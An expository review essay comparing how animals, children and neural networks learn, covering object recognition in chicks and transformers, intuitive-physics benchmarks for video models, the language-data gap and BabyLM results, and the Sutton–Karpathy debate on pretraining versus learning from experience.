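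To test the networks, the researchers froze them and trained a simple classifier on their outputs to tell the two objects apart. When the classifier was trained on 11 of the 12 viewing ranges and tested on the twelfth, the transformers did as well as the chicks or better. When it was trained on only one range and tested on the other 11, the transformers did about as well as the chicks. Untrained transformers did worst, and performance rose steadily as the number of training images grew from 1,250 to 80,000. A different kind of transformer, trained to fill in missing parts of a video, also matched the chicks.

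The bird and the machine had the same visual surroundings, but other parts of the comparison were unequal.

| | Chick | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Objects seen before the test | one | one |
| Images | about 3 million in a week, on a rough estimate | 80,000, each used 100 times |
| Choice of views | the chick's own movements | recorded in advance |
| Starting state | a brain with inherited wiring | random weights |
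| How the test worked | moving towards the familiar object | a classifier trained with labels |

The transformer probably had little advantage in the number of images. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick's visual system takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, assuming ten a second and half the day asleep. The transformer was trained on far fewer distinct images, repeated for a total of 8 million presentations.

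The labels are a more serious problem. The classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, whereas a chick saw the unfamiliar object only during the test and was never told which was which. Pandey and colleagues also tested a version with no labels at any stage, which scored significantly above chance, a weaker result than matching the chicks. The experiment therefore shows that views of one object contain enough information for a generic network to form a representation that stays stable across viewing angles, but not that the network could use that representation unaided, as a chick does.

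*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), from the same laboratory, sets a stricter standard. To meet it, a machine must learn from a single object without labels or rewards, and develop both the chicks' preference for that object and their ability to recognise it.

A built-in assumption about images improved learning here but was not essential. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors across the whole image, outscored the main transformers by 7.3 percent when both were trained with the same time-based rule.

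*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that transformers trained on simulated prenatal visual experience develop the large-scale organisation of a newborn's visual system. If brains work the same way, some of the structure present at birth is learned. Evolution would still have contributed, because an animal's own development generates its visual experience before birth.

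### Predicting what happens next in a video

Recognising an object from a new angle doesn't require any expectation about how it will behave. Garrido and colleagues tested for such expectations in V-JEPA, a network that learns from videos with parts hidden. One encoder turns the visible part of a video into a representation. A second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, processes the complete video. A predictor learns to predict the second encoder's representation of the hidden part. Because V-JEPA predicts representations instead of pixels, its encoder can discard unpredictable details.

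The researchers turned the same calculation into a measure of surprise. V-JEPA receives a few frames and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. Its surprise is

S = ‖p(f(past)) − g(future)‖₁,

where f and g are the two encoders, p is the predictor, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The researchers repeated this at every second frame and averaged the results. Of two matched videos, the one with the higher average counted as the impossible one. V-JEPA received no training on this task.

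V-JEPA, a network that predicts representations of video, identified which of two videos broke the laws of physics 98 percent of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66 percent on GRASP, another simulated set, and 62 percent on InfLevel, which uses real footage. Guessing gives 50 percent. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when asked to identify the impossible video. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicting representations, since the models also differed in size and training data.

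V-JEPA also scored above 70 percent on every property tested in IntPhys when it was trained on only 128 hours of instructional video. Those 128 hours are less than a tenth of what a five-month-old has seen, but V-JEPA went through each clip about 2,000 times during training, for a total equivalent to 30 years of video. Garrido and colleagues concluded that understanding intuitive physics doesn't require hardwired core knowledge.

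The researchers' own results limit that conclusion. V-JEPA did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but was close to chance when one object passed through another or failed to move when hit. The researchers suggest that such interactions may be rare in the training videos, or that learning about them may require acting on objects. For each property, they also chose the number of past frames that gave the best score. They found that using the same number for every property lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly, but *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports only 50.7 percent for the original V-JEPA on GRASP under one fixed setting.

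### A flaw in the test

A later discovery casts more doubt on the 98 percent. Each impossible video in IntPhys joins the start of one computer-generated clip to the end of another. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two clips have slightly different visual noise, about 1 or 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255. The noise therefore changes at the join, sometimes seconds before the impossible event becomes visible. A simple program that looks only for this change identified the impossible video in 99.8 percent of 6,480 pairs, with no information about objects or physics.

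The researchers repaired the videos by making the noise continuous and retested several networks, including their own, AVJ-WM. They did not retest the original V-JEPA. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

| Network | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, size H | 87.3 | 69.4 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2, size g | 64.3 | 64.7 | 51.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, size G | 92.4 | 64.6 | 47.2 |
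| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 | 49.0 |

Scores on the repaired IntPhys are still well above chance, so these networks learned something about how objects behave. But the finding that 128 hours of video are enough came from the original version and needs repeating on the repaired one. The flaw doesn't affect V-JEPA's results on real footage, where one version of the model scored 72 percent on object permanence, against 52.5 percent for untrained networks.

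Prediction error may also be a poor measure of physical surprise. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Only stopping on the platform and falling through the gap are physically possible. In both settings, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, so over the platform its error was higher for the normal event than for the ball passing through solid matter. Averaging the two settings would have hidden this. A fixed threshold for calling a video impossible wrongly flagged about 69 percent of the possible videos.

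*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that most evaluations average the error over large parts of the picture and long stretches of time, so a difference in error between two videos may come from something other than the violation. Psychologists face a similar problem with infants, who may look longer for reasons other than a broken expectation.

### The harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a more difficult benchmark with realistic scenery, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. It covers permanence, solidity, continuous motion and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). The videos come in sets of four, arranged so that the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball may roll straight down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick obstacle.

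People judged 96.4 percent of the main set correctly, by majority vote among three viewers. The highest-scoring video predictor in 2025, V-JEPA 2, got 57.5 percent, and the highest-scoring multimodal language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 55.6 percent, each with its best of several settings.

By late 2026, the language models had moved far ahead of the video predictors. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores of 77.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6 percent for Gemini-4 Argon on tests in which a model judges one video at a time. The scores appear on a public dashboard whose operator runs the tests itself, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Video predictors still performed at chance, even on the easier task of choosing between two matched videos.

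The ranking of model types in Garrido's comparison has therefore reversed. Multimodal models, which once did little better than untrained networks, now have the best scores on the harder test, though they still trail people by about 19 percentage points. This is progress in capability, but it is weak evidence about what can be learned from raw experience, because these models also learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe how objects behave.

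The video models may contain more information than their prediction errors show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the internal activity of various video models judge about 55 to 68 percent of IntPhys 2 videos correctly. With the same method, Hristov and colleagues got 57.9 percent from V-JEPA 2, and about 50 percent from a pixel-predicting network and from simple image statistics. Even with trained classifiers, the video models remain far less accurate than people.

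### Video from children's own cameras

Internet videos differ from what a child sees because someone has chosen the subject, pointed the camera and edited the footage. SAYCam, a collection of 472 hours of head-camera video, is closer to a child's view. Three children wore the cameras for one or two hours a week from the age of about 6 months to about two and a half years.

*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), by Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake, tested how much a generic network without strong built-in assumptions can learn from recordings from individual children. The networks trained without labels, and a simple classifier could use their representations to sort everyday objects into categories with high accuracy. Orhan and Lake continued this work in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*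 (2023). The only assumptions built into the networks were that images are made of smaller parts and that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues added the speech in one child's recordings and trained a network to match some words to the things they name. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) extended the approach from still images to video.

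This work showed that a child's surroundings contain enough information to learn many visual categories, but it didn't test expectations about physics. Garrido and colleagues suggested such a test, and Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, training V-JEPA on SAYCam and testing it on IntPhys 2. The model scored 50 percent, which is exactly chance. A pixel-predicting network trained on SAYCam got 53 percent, and V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of instructional video got 54 percent.

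This doesn't show that a child's visual experience is inadequate. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on 1.7 million hours of video, more than 3,600 times as much as SAYCam, scored only 52 percent on the same test. Scores on a benchmark can't be used to compare training data when every network is near chance. SAYCam also records only a small part of what the children saw, and it starts at 6 months, after infants have shown signs of object permanence.

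Su and colleagues propose that networks may be missing information about action. A child who turns her head or pushes a cup can compare what she did with what she then sees, while a network trained on recordings alone has no information about the movements that produced them. They suggest training on video paired with measurements of the camera wearer's motion.

Adding sound has not closed the gap so far. AVJ-WM learned from about 100,000 hours of video with sound and still scored at chance on IntPhys 2, although that test has no sound. Villar-Corrales and colleagues also made a test in which a model must match a sound to one of two videos, or a video to one of two sounds. AVJ-WM chose the correctly timed match for 88 percent of real recordings, compared with about 94 percent for people. But it was near chance at matching a sound to an object of the right size. It had evidently learned that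 sights and sounds coincide, but little about what physically causes the sounds.

### Inborn knowledge or an inborn way of learning

The virtual chamber experiments weaken the case for inborn knowledge in object recognition. A network that started with random weights learned a stable representation of an object from a narrow range of views, so a brain might do the same without inheriting any description of what objects look like.

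However, the learning rule treated images a fraction of a second apart as views of the same thing, which works only in a world where objects last and change gradually. This assumption is a small part of what core knowledge is supposed to provide. Evolution could build the same assumption into a brain by setting how long neurons stay active after an image appears. This would take up very little of the genome, which is too small to specify the brain's wiring in detail.

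The evidence on solidity and other physical expectations is less clear. No video predictor discussed here has learned them reliably from video alone, which counts against the claim that prediction is enough. But this failure is only weak evidence that infants inherit these expectations. The original V-JEPA handles only 3 or 4 seconds of video at a time and cannot act, while an infant has a longer memory and a body. Any of these differences could explain the failure.

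An experiment that matched experience more closely would be more informative. Chicks raised with a single object also develop object permanence. Researchers could train a network on simulated views from the same chamber and test whether it also expects hidden objects to persist. Pandey and colleagues propose extending their method to other core abilities in this way. If the network succeeded, a general learning rule would be enough to explain the chicks' success. If it failed despite having a comparable memory and control over its own movements, the case for inborn knowledge would be much stronger.

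## Why children learn language from far less data

Neural networks trained on raw video have had trouble learning about objects. Language models have learned language very well, but only from far more words than any child hears.

### How large the data gap is

Frank (2026) estimates in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that a child who is awake for 12 hours a day hears about 561,000 words a month. This estimate is based on recordings of 42 children, which average about 1,537 words an hour. At that rate, a child would hear 20 million words by age three and 87 million by age 13, which is close to the usual estimate of 100 million by early adolescence.

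Llama 3, a language model from Meta, learned from about 15 trillion tokens. In the English training data of Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 13 tokens correspond to about 10 words, and at that rate Llama 3 learned from 11.5 trillion words. The data gap is then

(11.5 × 10^12) / 10^8 = 115,000,

or about five orders of magnitude.

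Published estimates of the gap range from three to six orders of magnitude. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compares 15 trillion tokens with 100 million words but describes the gap as three to four orders. A gap that size would fit a model trained on between 100 billion and a trillion words, so the description seems to suit an earlier generation of models. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives ranges for both quantities. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) compares tens of millions of words with tens of trillions and puts the gap at six orders.

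| Source | Child's words | Model's training data | Orders of magnitude, by division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and colleagues | 10^8 by age 13 | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | 10^7 to 10^8 | 10^12 to 10^13 words | 4 to 6 |
| Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich | tens of millions | tens of trillions | 6 |

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing models with children of different ages. Llama 3's 11.5 trillion words are 115,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard, but about 575,000 times what a three-year-old has heard.

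All these ratios compare different achievements. A large model also learns programming, law and chemistry, often in many languages, which no child does by 13. The ratios therefore overstate how much text a network needs to learn the grammar of one language. Measuring that requires training networks on only as much language as a child receives.

### Training on a child's budget

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition held since 2023, limits the text used to train language models to 100 million words in its Strict track and 10 million in its Strict-Small track. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the other differs from it in one respect, as in "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

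Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, use about 90 percent as the standard for an individual person. The pooled judgments of the human testers reach 96 percent. They argue that the comparison with adults is fair because several studies find that children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

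According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the most consistent gains in the first competition came from new architectures, new training objectives, cleaner data and careful tuning. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between a model's score and the computation used to train it, even though the amount of text was fixed. Entrants could use more computation by training on the same text many times. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers considered hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, so since 2025 they have limited total exposure to about ten passes through the text.

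The table gives BLiMP scores in percent.

| System | Limit on passes | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | none | 81 | 86 |
| GPT-BERT, 2025 version | ten | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| AMLM, a 2025 winner | ten | 71.4 | – |
| RecursiveGPT, 2026 | ten | 72.2 | 80.7 |

GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. The 2025 version in the table reads only from left to right, so the limit on passes may not explain its whole drop. RecursiveGPT, by Gülbahar and colleagues, applies one block of the network 16 or 24 times in a row. This adds computation but no parameters, which matters because large networks tend to memorise small datasets. The design scored only about a point higher on BLiMP than ordinary transformers.

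Ten times as much text improved RecursiveGPT's score by 8.5 points. If the next tenfold increase added as much, the model would score close to 90 percent with a little over a billion words. Gains usually shrink as scores rise, so this estimate is probably optimistic. Even so, it suggests that for ordinary grammar the data gap may be one or two orders of magnitude rather than five.

Other abilities are much further behind. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry, developed by an automated AI research system, that led the public Strict-Small leaderboard on September 8, 2026. This entry and nine others near the top scored 67 to 73 percent on BLiMP. They scored 36 to 41 percent on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5 percent, and 17 to 29 percent on a test of tracking objects as they move, for example from a drawer to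 a box.

### Poverty of the stimulus

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not learn grammar from what they hear by statistics alone. His argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, was that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complex rules. He concluded that children are born with language-specific constraints, called Universal Grammar, that rule out most of the other grammars.

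English questions are a standard example. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child could explain this with the rule "move the first *is* to the front" or the rule "move the *is* of the main clause to the front". For "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule produces the incorrect "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while the second produces the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" If children seldom hear questions of this kind, they need some other reason to prefer the second rule, which depends on sentence structure.

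A language model has no built-in grammar, so a model that learned these rules from a child's input would be strong evidence against the argument. Bazin and colleagues find that none has done so reliably. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 65 percent on a set of such constructions after training on 10 million words. It did little better than chance on forming questions, and going from 10 to 50 million words did not help, whereas more text steadily improves scores on BLiMP. In another study, networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children also failed to follow the rule based on structure.

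These failures are consistent with Chomsky's argument but do not prove it. Bazin and colleagues point out that they show neither that Universal Grammar exists nor that learning syntax without it is impossible. The networks also lack a child's senses, memory and reasons to talk, any of which might matter. Large models can form such questions, which suggests that text contains enough information to learn the rule, but nobody has demonstrated a network learning it from as little language as a child hears.

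The scoring may also favour the models, because they only have to rank two sentences in these tests, while a person can judge a single sentence as good or bad.

### Models trained on one household's speech

The BabyLM data mixes transcribed conversation with subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles, whereas a child hears mostly one household. Feng and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 20 English-speaking families, using transcripts from head cameras worn by the children. On a grammar test with simple vocabulary, where guessing gives 50 percent, these models averaged 55 to 58 percent. The best model trained on all 20 families together reached 67 percent. On a test of basic world knowledge, every model scored about 50 percent.

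Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had noticeably different scores. They scored higher when the speech had stronger links between neighbouring words and more varied sequences of word types, such as nouns and verbs.

In a follow-up study, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained 144 models on equal samples of 100,000 words from 16 children. Each model predicted new speech from its own child's home better than speech from other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. About 95 percent of this advantage came from the 6 percent of test words missing from a model's training sample, which could include family names and words for unusual household objects. The models had mainly adapted to a household's vocabulary, and there was no sign that some homes provided better grammatical input. Mixing speech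 from more children, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, improved predictions for the whole group but had no clear effect on grammar.

The low grammar scores do not show what a whole childhood of speech can teach. At Frank's rate, 100,000 words is about five days of listening. The largest family's transcript covers less than six weeks, and all 20 together cover about five months. But the experiments do clarify the child's problem. Small networks become tied to the vocabulary of one home, while children in equally narrow surroundings learn a language they can use with anyone.

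### Children speed up

Frank's study compares how children and models learn as their experience grows. In many earlier accounts, a child learns a word by hearing it enough times, and each hearing adds to the total. Frank asked whether each hearing contributes the same amount as the child gets older.

The data came from 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, in three American datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. Parents had filled in a checklist of the words their child said, at least three times per child. The model gives the probability that a child produces a word as

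P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)),

where δ is the difficulty of the word and θ is the child's ability. Ability grows with age:

θ = ξ + κ ln(t/18) + ln H.

Here t is the child's age in months, ξ is the child's efficiency as a learner at 18 months, and H is the number of waking hours in a month, set at 365. The odds of saying a word, P/(1 − P), grow in proportion to t^κ, so the exponent κ measures acceleration. Every hour of listening counts equally if κ is 1, and later hours count for more if it is larger.

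If a child has a 10 percent chance of saying a certain word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months is about 13 percent with κ = 1 and about 78 percent with κ = 12.

Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. A model with κ fixed at 1 fitted far worse and implied that children would learn the checklist words at ages ranging from 5 months to 21 years. The accelerating model gave a range of 14 to 35 months, close to what parents reported. It also implies that children need fewer examples to learn a word as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

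For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. One analysis followed individual words during training. Another compared 180 models trained on 18 amounts of text, from half a million words upwards. Both measured how fast a word's surprisal (how improbable the model rated it) fell as the amount of text grew, and Frank converted the slope to the same scale as κ. The resulting exponents clustered around 1. Applying the models' curve-fitting method to the children's data still gave typical exponents of about 8 and 10 in two of the American datasets, so the difference does not come from the statistical method.

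Although children and models share a scale, κ describes which words children say, according to their parents, but how well models predict words. Frank acknowledges that the parents' checklists partly reflect how much a child talks, and that the evidence comes from fitting curves, not from experiments that change what children experience. The formula also counts age from birth. If a child began to accumulate useful evidence about words only at 12 months, and then did so at a constant rate, the exponent at 18 months would be 3 without any acceleration. A late start could therefore explain part of the effect, but not an exponent of 12.

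If children accelerate this much, they are not born with their full learning efficiency. They need a lot of repetition to learn their first words, and an explanation of the data gap must account for their improvement after that.

### Senses, conversation and simpler speech

A child can see a cup while someone names it, and can ask for it. This extra information could help explain why children need less data, but giving language models images or interaction has brought little benefit so far. Choshen and colleagues report that no BabyLM entry trained with images outperformed the organisers' baseline models, and that entries that learned by interacting with another model did not beat the best ones trained on text alone. The organisers dropped the separate tracks for images and interaction, partly because few people entered.

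These results are stronger evidence about current methods than about children. Captioned photographs and conversations with another language model are poor substitutes for a child's experience of handling a cup or wanting a drink.

The way adults talk to children seems to explain less than one might expect. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Frank notes that training models on simpler text first does not help either, and that parents do not usually match their speech closely to a child's level. Among the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, adults rarely address young children directly. But studies of children learning English find that speech addressed to the child matters much more than overheard speech. Directed speech may help children in ways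 that a transcript does not record, such as by holding their attention.

### Maturation and learning to learn

Children's memory and processing speed improve greatly during their first three years. A child who recognises familiar words faster has more time to work out the unfamiliar one in the same sentence. In the accumulator model, this means an older child needs fewer exposures to learn a word. A language model has no equivalent, because its architecture stays the same throughout training. If maturation explains much of the acceleration in word learning, evolution may have contributed a schedule for brain development more than any knowledge of language.

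Children also use what they already know to learn more. If a cup and a whisk are on the table, a child who knows only the word "cup" can guess what "pass me the whisk" refers to. Grammar provides further clues, since "she is daxing" suggests an action and "a dax" suggests a thing. Using knowledge this way could make learning accelerate even in a brain that did not mature. A growing vocabulary would not be enough, though, because Frank cites earlier simulations in which known words made later ones easier to learn and this alone did not create acceleration.

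Frank's data cannot separate the two explanations, because children grow older and learn more words at the same time. Studying older children who are starting a second language might help, since they have more mature brains but know few words of the new language.

Language models can learn from a few examples in a prompt, but this ability usually appears only after training on far more text than a child hears. Frank suggests that training designed to teach rapid learning may work better than ordinary pretraining.

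### A prior without any language in it

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich built a model of this kind, which also tests the idea that evolution supplies a prior. They argue that a child inherits expectations about what a language can be like, while an ordinary language model has to work these out from its training text. Their Prior-Fitted Language Model acquired its expectations from artificial sequences and saw no human text during training. A computer generated each sequence as follows:

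1. It drew a random network of 8 to 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1 and taking input from between two and eight nodes.
2. It gave each node a random rule for updating its number, chosen from six families that included simple sums, polynomials and decision trees, and added a little noise.
3. It let most nodes update at every step and a few only every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, up to 64. The slow nodes created connections between distant parts of the sequence.
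4. At every step, it recorded whether each of the first eight nodes was in the upper or lower half of its range. These eight yes-or-no values made one byte, the unit in which computers store text.

Each random network defines one "language", and the program never used the same one twice. Memorising a language was therefore useless to the model. It could predict the next byte only by working out the current language from the bytes so far. The ideal prediction is

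p(next | past) = Σ p(next | past, ℓ) p(ℓ | past),

where the sum runs over all possible languages ℓ (an integral, strictly speaking, since there is a continuum of them). Each language makes its own prediction, weighted by how probable it is given the sequence so far. As the sequence gets longer, the weight concentrates on the languages that fit it.

The model has about 300 million parameters and trained on 150 billion synthetic one-byte tokens. The researchers then froze the parameters and gave the model Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. After a million bytes of context, its error had fallen from 8 bits per byte, the level of uniform guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. Scores for different scripts are not directly comparable, because an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three.

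A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, or 11 days of a child's listening at Frank's rate. A network whose prior contained no words or grammar learned a lot about the statistics of a real language from that little text. This weakens the case that rapid learning requires a prior specific to language. However, the model predicts Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models trained on trillions of tokens. The experiment also measured prediction rather than grammar, and a model can predict many bytes from common spellings and phrases without knowing which *is* to move in a question.

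The model's training data contained no real text, but real language also influenced the prior indirectly, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the generator's training settings according to how well the resulting model transferred to natural language. They used different settings for the samples whose statistics, such as symbol frequencies, they compared with those of real text. The training settings are a short list of ranges, so they can carry only a little information about language. Evolution could have shaped a child's prior in a similar way, by keeping the variants that learned real languages best.

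The method moves much of the data requirement into the outer loop, as Kotar and Tuckute's inherited wiring plan did. The synthetic sequences total the equivalent of about 30 billion English words, 300 times what a child hears by early adolescence. But a computer can generate them without limit or human writers.

A genome could not easily hold the finished model, because its 295 million parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 4.7 billion bits, nearly three quarters of the human genome's capacity. The rules for generating the sequences are short enough to fit. To benefit from those rules alone, a brain would have to generate its own practice sequences and learn from them before hearing much speech.

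## Training on human data as a substitute for evolution

People wrote most of the data used to train language models, so training may skip much of the search that evolution needed. How capable a model can become this way depends on what people wrote down and on whether a system that starts by copying them can go on to make new discoveries.

### Searching for a string and copying it

Suppose a machine holds a hidden string of 100 bits and accepts guesses. If it reports only whether the whole guess is right, each failure rules out just one of the 2^100 possible strings, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion guesses a second, the search would take about 20 trillion years on average.

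Now suppose the machine reports how many bits are right. A searcher can flip one randomly chosen bit at a time and keep the change if the score rises. The first guess will have about 50 wrong bits. When k bits are wrong, hitting one of them takes 100/k tries on average, so the whole search takes about

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 450 tries.

Someone who sees the string once can copy it without guessing. Even a flawed copy removes nearly all of the work, as the table shows.

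| What the searcher has | Guesses needed |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | about 6 × 10^29 on average |
| The number of correct bits | about 450 on average |
| A copy with up to 5 wrong bits, then pass or fail | at most 79 million |
| A copy with 40 bits missing, then pass or fail | at most 1.1 × 10^12 |
| A perfect copy | none |

At a billion guesses a second, repairing the copy with five errors takes less than a tenth of a second, and filling in 40 missing bits takes at most 18 minutes. Filling in 80 could take 38 million years, because the time needed rises exponentially with the number of missing bits.

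Natural selection lies between the first two rows, because an animal's survival is a crude score for all its traits together. Pretraining is much closer to copying. The loss after each prediction depends on the token that the human author wrote, so the model learns from the right answer, not just a score. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model resembles the search that begins with a flawed copy.

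The example overstates the value of copying, because someone had to find the string first. Copying that string also doesn't help with a second machine that has a different one, while someone who had learned a good search method could use it again.

### What people write down

Text is full of results that took many failures to find, such as recipes, proofs and working programs. In his interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Nobody could work them all out alone. Each generation imitates its elders and perhaps improves a step or two. A written account would let a reader skip most of those generations of trial and error.

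Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, argues that evolution gave people a bias towards following instructions. Kumar points out that people can often do an unfamiliar task correctly at the first attempt after reading instructions, while macaques need many trials to learn even a simple link between a signal and a response. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, children copied all of an adult's actions, including pointless ones, while chimpanzees left the pointless ones out. This comparison doesn't show that the bias is inborn, since children also grow up among people who teach them, but it does suggest that copying is a large part of how people learn to do things no other animal can.

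Text also records some reasoning, in worked solutions, arguments and explanations of how someone fixed a program. It seldom records abandoned attempts, and it leaves out many skills altogether. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), the computer scientist Richard Sutton observes that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris but not which muscles to move to say "Paris". His former student Khurram Javed adds that copying Sutton's muscle movements exactly would produce a different sound, because their mouths differ. Javed also mentions that elite athletes sometimes invent private names for what they do and sometimes have no name for it.

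Text records what human brains did, but not the learning rules inside them or the evolutionary search that produced the brains and those rules.

### Sutton's case against imitation

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods which improve with more computation, such as search and learning, keep overtaking methods built on human knowledge. Many researchers saw large language models as a triumph of this principle. When Patel interviewed him in September 2025, Sutton said such models were the wrong place to start.

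Sutton follows the AI pioneer John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. His main argument is that predicting the next token is not a goal in his sense, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, no action is better than another, and there is no right thing to say. Patel suggested that imitation could supply a good prior for later experience to build on. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be a first guess about some truth, and that a system without a standard of truth has nothing to guess about.

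Sutton also denied that language models have a model of the world. He argued that they can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. If a conversation takes an unexpected turn, the model's parameters stay the same, so in his view it learns nothing from the surprise. Patel countered that a model can notice a mistake partway through a mathematics problem and try another approach. Sutton did not count this as learning from a surprise, which he thought required a lasting change.

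Sutton then said that supervised learning, in which a learner receives examples of the correct output, never happens in nature. An infant waves its hands and moves its eyes without anyone showing it the right movements. It tries things and sees what happens. Sutton accepted Henrich's account of culture but regarded culture as a thin layer over trial and error. He said that researchers who understood a squirrel would be nearly all the way to understanding human intelligence.

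Patel's best counterexample was a language model that had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Sutton granted that such a system has a goal, but said that mathematics involves working out the consequences of known rules, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

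This concession weakens the argument about goals. In the hidden-string example, a flawed copy is useless to someone who can never test it. Once the machine reports pass or fail, the same copy becomes a first guess at a true answer, which is what Sutton requires of prior knowledge. His objection therefore applies to pretraining alone, and much less to a pretrained model that then learns from a reward.

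Sutton's other reason for avoiding human data is historical. He agrees that, in principle, a system could start with human knowledge and then switch to methods that scale. In practice, he says, researchers who start that way find it hard to stop relying on human knowledge and lose to those who never did. His main example is Go, where AlphaZero learned without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started from them.

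### Karpathy's reply

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, answered within days in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He accepts that animals don't learn by supervised learning, because they watch others but nothing forces their own movements to match. The nearest case he can think of is an adult holding a child's hand to guide a spoon, and even then the child's brain may not be learning from the movement itself. He also agrees that language models depend on people at every stage, from the training text to the design of the reinforcement learning tasks.

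Karpathy doubts that anyone could find a single algorithm that learns everything from experience. He thinks the usual examples, AlphaZero and animals, don't show that it's possible, because Go is too simple and closed to be a guide to the real world and animals don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning system does. Evolution has already given its brain a good starting state, and much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing.

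Artificial networks have billions of parameters that need a good starting state. Rerunning evolution to find one is impractical, but the internet has plenty of text to train on. Andrej Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution." It gets the network to a point where reinforcement learning can work.

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy recalled an early OpenAI project to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without first pretraining it on human data. Pressing keys at random almost never earned a reward, so the agent had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which already have most of the abilities the task requires, and the agents work far better.

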